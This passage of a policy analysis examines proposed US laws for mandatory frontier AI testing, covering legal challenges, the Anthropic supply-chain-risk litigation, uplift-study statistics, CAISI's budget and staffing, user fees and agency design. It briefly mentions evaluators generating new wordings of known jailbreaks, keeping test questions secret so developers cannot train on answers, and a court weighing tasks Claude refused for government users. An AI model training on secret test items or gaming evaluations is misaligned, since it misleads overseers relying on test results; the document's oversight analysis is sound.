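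Congress can allow warrantless inspections in "closely regulated" industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which governments have regulated for centuries, so frontier AI is unlikely to qualify. SAFE's evaluators could work inside companies that agreed to admit them, but the statute should let Commerce obtain a warrant to enter those that refused.

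A developer could raise the same objection to a private verifier. The Supreme Court has treated searches by private companies as government searches when federal rules strongly encouraged them, and the FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring developers to give verifiers access. The government would reply that the July bill sends refusals to a court, which can decide whether the demand is reasonable before anyone enters. The daily fine weakens that reply because, in *Patel*, the Court wanted businesses to have a chance to contest a demand before they faced penalties for refusing it. Congress could solve the problem by starting the fine only after a judge upholds the demand.

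Trade secrets are property, so a company may be entitled to compensation if the government discloses them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court found that a company could have a claim if the government disclosed data that a statute had promised to keep confidential. It found no claim where the company had known from the start that the agency might disclose the data. Such claims threaten publication rules more than testing itself, because evaluators can study Heron without publishing how it works. Courts also usually award money in these cases, which would leave the testing programme in place.

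### A hearing before or after the order

The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important. In an emergency, the government can act first and hear the company afterwards. Two courts applied this rule to an AI developer in 2026 and reached opposite results.

In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

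| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the statute covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Hearing | The Pentagon owed one beforehand, because it had shown no urgency | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Evidence of risk | No sound basis for expecting sabotage | Ample support, including tasks Claude had refused to do for government users |
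| Free speech | The Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute |

In the California case, the Pentagon's main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it couldn't reach a model once the military had deployed it. The judge found that the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake if asked. She relied on an August D.C. Circuit ruling about Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker. Under that ruling, unless there is a particular need for urgency, the government must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing, before labelling it a security risk.

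The law isn't settled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both cases concerned the government's choice of suppliers, whereas blocking Heron's sale to everyone would take more from its developer, which should strengthen the developer's claim to an early hearing.

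The July FRONTIER Act could satisfy either court because it requires advance notice except in urgent cases. It might not if the Secretary claimed urgency in every case. Existing export powers are more vulnerable to legal challenge because Commerce can send letters without warning.

### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires agencies to propose rules publicly and answer comments. An agency can skip these steps for good cause, such as an emergency. Courts can strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or gave no sensible explanation.

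Congress exempted most export-control decisions from these requirements, so a developer has fewer ways to challenge Commerce's procedure, even though Commerce's legal authority to restrict a model under export law is doubtful. A testing statute would put the agency's authority on firmer ground, but it would also give developers more ways to challenge its procedure unless Congress wrote in a similar exemption. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary procedure may be too slow for AI and consider it one of the main obstacles to an approval system.

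Commerce could save time by setting the level of danger and the testing method in a rule, then updating the individual test tasks as models improved. It would have to disclose enough for outsiders to criticise the method, but could keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

Judges are usually cautious about overruling an agency's scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court told courts to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontier of science. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported similar caution at a D.C. Circuit hearing in May, where two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, might justify the Pentagon's supply-risk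 label.

The California ruling shows when a court can stop deferring to the government. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo that an official wrote one business day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The government later changed its explanation of the risk. It also claimed that no milder measure would work but discussed none. Commerce could make the same mistake by banning Heron outright when a narrower order might be enough.

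### A disputed test result

Suppose a rule lets Commerce block a model if an uplift study finds that it raises the share of novices who finish their laboratory tasks by more than 10 percentage points. Evaluators give the model Heron to 60 novices and a search engine to another 60. In the Heron group, 27 people (45%) finish, compared with 18 (30%) in the search engine group. The measured increase is 15 points, so Commerce blocks Heron.

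The developer points out that the groups were small. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 60 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 60) ≈ 8.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −2 to 32 points, so the result is consistent both with Heron giving no help and with Heron doubling the success rate. If the evaluators had no other evidence, they could estimate about a 72% chance that the true increase exceeds 10 points.

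Who wins depends largely on how Commerce worded its rule:

| What the rule requires for a block | Likely winner |
|---|---|
| A measured increase above 10 points | Commerce |
| A true increase that is more likely than not above 10 points | Commerce, if the judge accepts the 72% estimate |
| 95% confidence that the true increase is above 10 points | Developer |
| The developer's failure to show with 95% confidence that the true increase is below 10 points | Commerce |

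If the rule required 95% confidence and the success rates stayed the same, Commerce would need about 700 people in each group. Few agencies could run such a study in the two months before Heron's launch. A rule that let Commerce act on a measured increase would be easier to enforce, but it would sometimes block a harmless model. Commerce would have to explain why it accepted that error to avoid a worse one when it made the rule. If the limit appeared only in a guideline, Commerce would have to defend it anew in each case.

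The judge would review the evidence Commerce had when it decided, not repeat the experiment. She would ask whether Commerce followed its own method, gave the developer the data and answered the developer's statistical objection. Commerce should admit that the interval is wide and explain why it acted anyway. If it claimed that the study proved Heron dangerous, the judge could find that the evidence contradicted its explanation. Commerce would also need a good reason for leaving on sale a rival's model that had scored similarly.

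Winning might not help the developer much. A judge can send a weak decision back for a better explanation, sometimes leaving the block in place while the agency writes one. The court could pause the block while it heard the case, but the D.C. Circuit refused to do that for Anthropic in April. The Clearinghouse quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. Even on a fast schedule, the D.C. Circuit took 200 days from Anthropic's petition to its ruling, longer than the maximum of 134 days that a provisional order and the first final order would together last under the July FRONTIER Act.

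A case can also end without a ruling if the government withdraws the order. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued over the export controls. It claimed that the government had exceeded export-control and emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit after it regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. After a similar change in a dispute over computer files for 3-D printed guns, the government asked the judge to dismiss the case because the State Department no longer regulated those exports, according to the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023).

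Courts can decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and would always end too soon for a court to rule. Until a court does so in a case about AI models, Commerce could repeat a short restriction without any ruling on whether it is legal.

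## Staff, money and computing power

Commerce would need qualified staff to test Heron and defend a block in court, but it employs few. CAISI, its only office that tests frontier models, has a smaller budget than many university laboratories and no permanent director.

### What the agencies have now

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives $15 million because it includes this year's half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million.

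Companies' safety reports suggest funding matters. The reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. But in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments, so the public record may understate CAISI's work.

CAISI has also kept losing its leaders. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director in April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST is now filling in. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor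 coordination with Commerce. CAISI is so small that losing three senior people would weaken it, even if they kept working on the same problems at the White House.

NIST as a whole is far larger than CAISI. A March budget presentation by NIST (2026) shows $843.9 million for its laboratory programmes in fiscal 2026, down from $857.2 million the year before. The drop is larger than CAISI's annual allocation. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Congress had rejected a 43% cut.

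BIS has more enforcement staff. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, and it has had roughly 150 criminal investigators in recent years. They know how to trace a shipment, interview a reluctant witness and prepare a case for prosecutors. But they must also police all the country's exports, and few of them could tell whether a developer had tested a model properly.

### How many evaluators a mandate needs

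Six developers that each release five covered models a year would send the agency 30 models to test. If 16 people spend six weeks on each model, and each evaluator works 44 weeks a year after leave, holidays and training, the agency needs about 65 full-time evaluators:

6 × 5 × 16 × 6 = 2,880 person-weeks

2,880 ÷ 44 ≈ 65

A team for Heron might have five machine-learning engineers to run the model and draw out its abilities, four biologists, three hacking specialists, two statisticians, a lawyer, and an inspector to check the company's records. The rarest skill would limit how many teams the agency could form. With only eight biologists, it could staff two teams and test about 15 models a year, however many engineers it hired.

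Sixty-five evaluators make four full teams, which is enough only if releases are spread evenly over the year. Developers often launch within days of each other. If all six developers submitted a model in the same week, two would wait six weeks for a free team. If Heron, which is due to launch two months after training, were one of the two, its test would finish more than three weeks late.

The think tank IFP has published cost figures that make it possible to price such a team. It puts the full annual cost of an employee at about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200. It assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones and adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads. It then adds 10% of that total for contractors and 8% for computing. With one support employee for every eight evaluators, the agency would have 73 staff and cost about $33 million a year:

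73 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $33 million

This pays for running tests but not for developing them. IFP budgets $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, nearly twice the $13.7 million it sets aside for running them and following the field. It expects the early development work to taper off because a test can last many years before needing major changes. The quick defeat of AISI's Zero Energy range suggests that tests won't last that long, so a testing agency would need to keep its test builders. IFP's $24.6 million would pay for about 70 of them, and adding them to the 65 evaluators would bring the agency's total cost to about $69 million.

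IFP estimates that a limited CAISI would need $26 million, and that one able to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. Those tasks go beyond testing and include work on international standards. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what the agency needs, because the cost of testing Heron doesn't depend on the size of the government.

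### Updates, internal models and wider definitions

The basic estimate covers only major public releases. The table shows how many more evaluators the agency would need if the law covered other systems too.

| What the law adds | Assumed workload | Extra person-weeks | Extra evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to released models | A short test every two weeks for each of six developers, by 4 people for 1 week | 624 | 14 |
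| Internal models | Four a year for each developer, with the full test | 2,304 | 52 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and medicine | 1,000 products a year, tested by 3 people for 2 weeks | 6,000 | 136 |

With all three additions, the agency would need about 268 evaluators. Short tests of updates take few resources as long as they rarely lead to a full test. The resources needed for internal testing depend on how often a model that has passed goes on sale unchanged, because the agency could reuse most of the first result for those models.

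Defining high risk by use adds the most work, even though each test is short. A thousand products is also a conservative guess, since thousands of companies sell software to employers, banks and hospitals. The EU avoids most of this work by letting the makers of most listed systems assess themselves. Congress could do the same for high-risk uses and reserve government testing for frontier models.

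AI tools could reduce the workload by running sets of questions, writing new wordings of a known jailbreak, sorting transcripts and comparing a company's reports with its logs. If they halved the time for half of the work, the agency could test the 30 major releases with 49 evaluators instead of 65. They would help less with a biology study in which novices spend weeks at a laboratory bench. People would also have to check the tools' work, since METR found its own transcript-reading agents often unreliable. The agency shouldn't let a developer's model grade that developer's products, so it would need tools from several companies.

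### When the agency falls behind

If Congress paid for 55 evaluators instead of 65, the agency could finish about 25 tests a year but would receive 30 models. Five models would be waiting after one year and ten after two. A model submitted at that point would wait almost five months for its test to begin, and a developer with five releases a year would have two newer models ready by then.

NIST already has a queue of this kind. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must choose products that NIST and its Canadian partner have validated. A private laboratory tests each cryptographic module (the part of a product that does the encrypting), and government staff review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. The vendor pays the laboratory and also pays NIST a fee. By 2024 hundreds of modules were in the process, and vendors commonly waited more than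 a year after the laboratory finished its work.

The queue grew while NIST was moving to a new standard, FIPS 140-3. Laboratories could test against the new standard from September 2020, and certificates under the old one were due to become invalid for new purchases in September 2026. To reduce the backlog, NIST offered some vendors a lighter review and a two-year certificate instead of the usual five-year one.

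The delay can also make products less secure. A certificate covers a particular version of a module, so a vendor that fixes a flaw may have to sell an unvalidated product while it waits for a new certificate. In January 2025 FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, responded with a policy that lets providers use an updated module before NIST has validated the update. A testing law for AI would need a similar exception for urgent safety fixes. Otherwise Heron's developer might have to leave a known jailbreak unfixed until the agency could retest the model.

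Private testing did not prevent this queue, because NIST's reviewers still had to read what the laboratories sent. The MONITOR Act would put Commerce in the same position by requiring government approval after a private verifier's assessment. Modules stay in use for years, so a vendor can survive a long wait, but a developer that releases five AI models a year replaces its latest one about every ten weeks.

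### Hiring people who could work for the developers

A CAISI engineer could earn several times as much at one of the companies CAISI tests. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025, which is the figure IFP uses. Late that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that stock-based pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee at OpenAI.

An engineer who moves from a developer to the agency may also have to give up shares. Federal employees may not work on matters that affect their own financial interests, so a former OpenAI engineer who kept OpenAI stock couldn't test its models and probably couldn't test its competitors' either. That would leave the engineer little useful work in an office that tests frontier models. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice.

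However, with more money, CAISI could probably hire many more people before the pay ceiling stopped it. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, close to the American ceiling at recent exchange rates, and it has more than three times CAISI's staff. Recruitment is easier for AISI because engineers earn less in London than in San Francisco, but Transformer writes that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

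The government can already pay senior staff more than the ordinary pay scale allows. IFP suggests using NIST's special scientific posts or hiring outside the normal civil-service system. Congress could allow even higher pay, as it did in 2016 when it let the FDA pay some scientific staff as much as the president's salary of $400,000. CAISI could also borrow people from universities and other agencies, but IFP calls these arrangements piecemeal and doubts they could sustain even a limited centre.

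Establishing CAISI in law would help it recruit, because a scientist who leaves a secure job wants some assurance that the new office will still exist in two years. Higher pay won't reassure a candidate who saw the last outside director lose the job after four days. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress to protect CAISI's mission from political turnover and increase its funding.

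Security clearances add further delay. In late 2024 a new top-secret clearance took about eight months on average. An evaluator who applied on the day the July FRONTIER Act became law would probably still be waiting when the new office's main rules were due, about six months later. Until new staff have clearances, the office would have to borrow people who already hold them, many of whom work in the Energy Department's laboratories.

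### Computing power and secure rooms

At IFP's rate, the $33 million agency would have about $2.2 million a year for computing, or $75,000 for each of its 30 tests. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, $75,000 would pay for about 450 runs. If a model never failed in those runs, evaluators could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would cost about $500,000.

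Congress could solve much of this problem by requiring developers to let evaluators use their models free of charge. The developer of a closed model already has the hardware to run it, and the extra cost of testing is small compared with the cost of training. Free access would also stop a company from weakening a test by charging high prices. The agency would still need its own computers for open-weight models and for tests that the developer shouldn't watch.

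Classified tests also need secure computers, and the America First Policy Institute calls for rapidly adding more of them for sensitive AI work. Commerce could build a secure room at each of the six developers or bring all their models to one government site. A single site would probably be cheaper to run, but it would hold the main asset of every leading American AI company. That would make it an obvious target for foreign spies, and the agency would need a large security staff to protect it.

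### What the bills would pay for

Congress normally authorises spending on an office up to a certain amount, then appropriates the money in a separate law, often at a lower level. The table shows how many tests several proposed budgets would pay for at IFP's rates. These estimates are generous because they count the whole budget as money for running tests, with nothing spent on building them.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Evaluators | Tests a year |
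|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's current allocation | 20 | 9 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | 39 | 18 |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 53 | 24 |
| $33 million | The estimate for 30 tests | 65 | 30 |
| $100 million | The June Great American AI Act draft | 196 | 90 |

Politicians in both parties say CAISI needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Representative Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. House members also argued for funding NIST and CAISI in an April letter published by ARI (2026).

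Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Transformer reports that the bill's supporters wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule limited it to $20 million. The bill also allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study how much money the centre needs and whether it should become a separate agency within the department (House Science Committee, 2026). The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none in June. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

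Commerce could find some money without waiting for Congress. IFP points to NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which managers can reallocate, and to a departmental fund that usually has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off expenses. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $33 million would take 2.7% of what NIST spends on its laboratory programmes. Laboratories that had just absorbed a cut would object, and a later commerce secretary could move the money back.

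The July FRONTIER Act would give a new office much bigger duties than CAISI's, with far less provision for funding them. The LessWrong complaint that the bill barely creates this office is fair, because neither the House text's provisions on the office nor the summary from Rep. Trahan's office authorises a budget or special hiring powers. The June draft included both for CAISI. Even Mitt Romney's short-lived 2024 Senate bill had a section on appropriations.

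The July bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the small cost of registering them. The fee clause also doesn't authorize the office to keep the money, and federal agencies must normally send what they collect to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it.

The new office could manage with fewer evaluators than the basic estimate, because private verifiers would do most of the testing. It would mainly need people to read reports and write rules. With six developers in the bill's highest tier, it would receive at least 24 summaries of internal risks, 12 verifiers' reports, 12 company responses and 6 compliance audits a year. It would also have to review every developer's incident reports. A few dozen good people could handle these 54 documents and a moderate number of incidents. The start would be hardest, because the Under Secretary would have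 180 days to complete three sets of rules, with public comments, while still hiring. The commerce secretary could at least appoint the Under Secretary without waiting for a Senate vote.

To address the complaint, the full text of Trahan's revised bill would need to authorise a specific budget, let the office hire technical staff at salaries above the normal limits, and allow it to keep fees that cover all its work. A new title for the Under Secretary or a longer list of duties wouldn't help.

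### How drug companies pay for the FDA's reviews

In the early 1990s the FDA had too few staff to review new drugs promptly, and drug companies agreed to pay for more. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays a fee when it applies for approval of a drug, whether or not the FDA approves it, and the FDA promises to meet deadlines for its decisions. In fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million.

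GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. In a 2003 article in *Health Affairs*, Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues concluded that reviews became faster because the FDA had more staff, and that it made no difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. On this evidence, a testing agency could work as quickly with an ordinary appropriation as with fees, provided Congress kept supplying the money.

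Developers could easily afford to pay. If six of them split the basic estimate of $33 million a year, each would owe about $5.5 million a year, or $1.1 million per model. That is 0.3% of annual revenue for a company at the FRONTIER Act's threshold for needing a verifier, which is about $1.7 billion. Even the $69 million agency with its own test builders would cost each developer less than $12 million.

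### Whether fees buy leniency

The main objection to fees is that an agency will be reluctant to offend the companies that pay its staff. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Companies therefore have a regular chance to complain about the FDA while its budget is at stake.

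The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that the FDA later withdrew 3.5% of the drugs it had approved in the first eight years of the fees, compared with 3.1% for the eight years before. So few drugs are withdrawn that a difference this small could easily be chance. In 2008 Carpenter and other researchers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, and the result depends on a small number of withdrawals. If the result is right, the danger comes from the deadlines attached to the fees, since reviewers short of time may approve a drug they would otherwise have examined for longer.

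Faster reviews also helped patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that withdrawn drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. A similar calculation for AI would be much harder, because it is unclear how many lives, if any, would be lost by delaying Heron for a month, or how many people an engineered epidemic could kill at most.

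Dependence on fees could be a bigger problem for an AI agency than for the FDA, which collects them from hundreds of companies. If six developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a sixth of the agency's income. If one merged with a competitor or stopped training frontier models, the agency might have to lay off an entire testing team. A developer unhappy with a result could also join the other five in lobbying Congress to let the fees expire.

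Congress could reduce these risks by charging each developer a fixed annual fee based on its size, so that the agency earned nothing extra by testing quickly or attracting more submissions. Congress could also let the agency keep a year's income in reserve, set the testing deadlines itself instead of leaving them to negotiation, and pay part of the budget from taxes. The FDA may collect its drug fees only if Congress also appropriates a minimum amount, which stops Congress from shifting the whole cost to industry. But GAO found that protecting the money for drug reviews left the FDA with a smaller share of its budget for other work. At Commerce, the work that lost funding could be investigating incidents after a model's release, which developers would have little reason to pay for.

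## An existing department or a separate regulator

A separate AI agency would need about as many biologists, engineers and inspectors as an office in the Commerce Department, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool. The choice between the two mainly affects how soon testing could start, what else the people in charge are responsible for, and who can fire them.

### The case for each arrangement

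Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, argues that the United States needs a dedicated agency now because of AI's risks and the public's growing worry about them. Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, prefers five members to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. The commission would investigate companies, write rules, demand regular reports and impose fines. Sunstein is undecided about whether it should also license models, so Heron's developer might not need the commission's permission to release the model.

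Some developers once favoured a separate agency too. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that he would create one to license the most capable models. At the same hearing Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by the agencies that already oversee those uses. Senator Blumenthal warned that companies would outmanoeuvre a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. He and Senator Hawley nevertheless proposed an independent licensing body that September. Their 2025 bill instead gives the testing programme to the Energy Department.

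The White House also prefers existing regulators and said in March 2026 that they already have the subject expertise. Senator Cantwell's framework takes a similar approach to frontier models but with much stricter rules. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, experts at NIST would write enforceable standards in coordination with other agencies, and a model would need an independent audit against those standards before release.

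Speed is the best argument for Commerce. CAISI already has working tests and agreements with five developers, and the bill approved by the House Science Committee would give the commerce secretary only three months to appoint CAISI's director. A new agency would need a leader, offices, a payroll system and staff with security clearances before it could examine Heron. President Obama signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director for another two years.

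However, a new agency can start quickly if it takes over an existing one's staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened 100 days after President Ford signed the law creating it, because its inspectors and engineers already worked for its predecessor. Congress could move CAISI into a separate AI agency in the same way. The move would probably distract CAISI's staff for some months, but that is a short time compared with the 18 months developers would have before most of the SAFE draft took effect.

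The argument from expertise also depends on which agency houses CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors. Keeping one team of evaluators in Commerce and building another elsewhere would be wasteful with so few companies to examine. If Congress wants a separate agency, it should move CAISI's staff there so that the two don't compete for the same people.

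### Promoting an industry while policing it

Commerce is supposed to help American companies sell their products. When Secretary Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, the department said CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An official who also had to enforce mandatory testing might have to block Heron and then argue that Europe was treating its developer too harshly.

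A dual mission can have advantages. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would promote research and share AI's benefits while monitoring safeguards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Countries would have more reason to accept inspections from an agency that also helped them. CAISI's free testing has a similar appeal for developers.

Companies also cooperate with NIST partly because it cannot punish them. It calls itself a non-regulatory agency, and firms have long helped it write its standards. If NIST's evaluators could block a release, Heron's engineers would have a reason to stop volunteering their worries about the model. A statute could require the developer to hand over Heron and its records, but getting engineers to share unconfirmed suspicions by law would be much harder.

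Aviation has a partial solution. Pilots and mechanics can confidentially report their own mistakes through a system that the FAA funds. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots and mechanics were reluctant to confess to their regulator. Congress could similarly keep CAISI as a testing partner and give the power to punish to another office. The July FRONTIER Act might allow this, since it gives the powers to a new Under Secretary and, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, never mentions CAISI. The SAFE draft would instead make CAISI a regulator.

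Commerce is also open to political pressure, because the president can fire the secretary at will. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) notes that Collin Burns, who directed CAISI for four days, had come from a company then in conflict with the administration. He may have been removed for another reason, but a future director would have grounds to fear losing the job over an unwelcome finding or a former employer.

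### Coordination and blame

Under either arrangement, the lead agency would need help from others, such as the Energy Department and the NSA. Sunstein's commission might sometimes have to consult the secretaries of defense and state and the White House budget director. A Commerce office would have a small advantage because the commerce secretary sits in the cabinet with the people whose help the office would need.

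The current division of work is confusing even without a new agency. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the Treasury, which helps lead the voluntary review of models, as relatively new to AI. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objects that the NSA director both sets the benchmark and decides which models meet it. In October, Senator Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to take a comprehensive approach, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

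Giving one official the final decision would make it clearer whom to blame. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* says the company's draft would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. If Heron then caused a disaster, the commerce secretary couldn't say the decision had belonged to the Treasury or the NSA. But a developer that wanted to avoid a block would also know which official to lobby.

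### Nuclear power, offshore drilling and aviation

Congress or the executive has tried to separate promotion from safety in at least three industries, each time in a different way.

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage nuclear power and protect the public from it. By the early 1970s it had lost much of its credibility. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that its rules for reviewing the environmental effects of reactors broke the law. Hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some government reactor experts doubted the AEC's assumptions about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, gave reactor safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and moved research and promotion to a body that later became part of the Energy Department.

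NRC commissioners no longer had to help the industry grow, but the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the new agency and kept their old habits. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, and that the agency was too preoccupied with licensing plants to give safety enough attention. A valve had failed in a similar way at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and nobody had made sure that the Pennsylvania operators learned from it. The investigators also considered the five commissioners poorly organised to manage the agency and wanted a single administrator to replace them. This weakens Sunstein's case for a five-member body, at least in an emergency.

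Later critics made the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety had too little reason to care about the benefits of nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit those benefits. An AI agency responsible only for safety might give full weight to the epidemic Heron could cause and too little to the drugs it could help discover.

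The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, had a more direct conflict of interest because it leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A presidential commission found that the agency had pursued revenue at the expense of safety, and that its inspectors lacked the money and training to keep up with deepwater drilling.

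Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's breakup a month after the explosion. By October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, revenue and safety, so the inspectors no longer worked for the managers who collected the money. But all three offices still answered to the same secretary, and separation did not by itself improve inspections. In 2016 GAO found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses, and that the bureau still investigated accidents using procedures from before the spill. The presidential commission had asked Congress to create an independent safety agency inside the department. Congress did not, so a later secretary could reverse Salazar's order without congressional approval.

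Congress changed the FAA's legal duties but little else. Since 1958 the agency had been responsible for both promoting aviation and making it safe. In May 1996 a cargo hold fire brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators partly blamed the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds despite a warning after an earlier fire. That October Congress removed the duty to promote air commerce and made safety the highest priority. But the lawmakers who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, only to address a public perception that its two duties conflicted.

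The FAA stayed close to the airlines. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised an FAA office for an overly collaborative relationship with Southwest Airlines, which had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. The FAA also delegated more of its work to Boeing, which contributed to the problems with the 737 MAX.

Separation removed one motive for leniency in the nuclear and offshore cases, but it didn't give regulators skilled inspectors or better information about what companies were doing. A dedicated AI regulator with CAISI's current budget would have the same trouble testing Heron as CAISI does. The offshore case is closest to what Congress is considering, because a new Under Secretary would be separate from Commerce's trade promoters but work for the same secretary.

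### Trump v. Slaughter

Supporters of separate agencies have usually hoped to protect them from the White House as well as from industry. Congress limited the president's control by allowing him to fire commission members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and Congress used it for dozens of other agencies.

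In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. A commission that made Heron's developer submit to tests and fined it for refusing would be using that power in much the same way.

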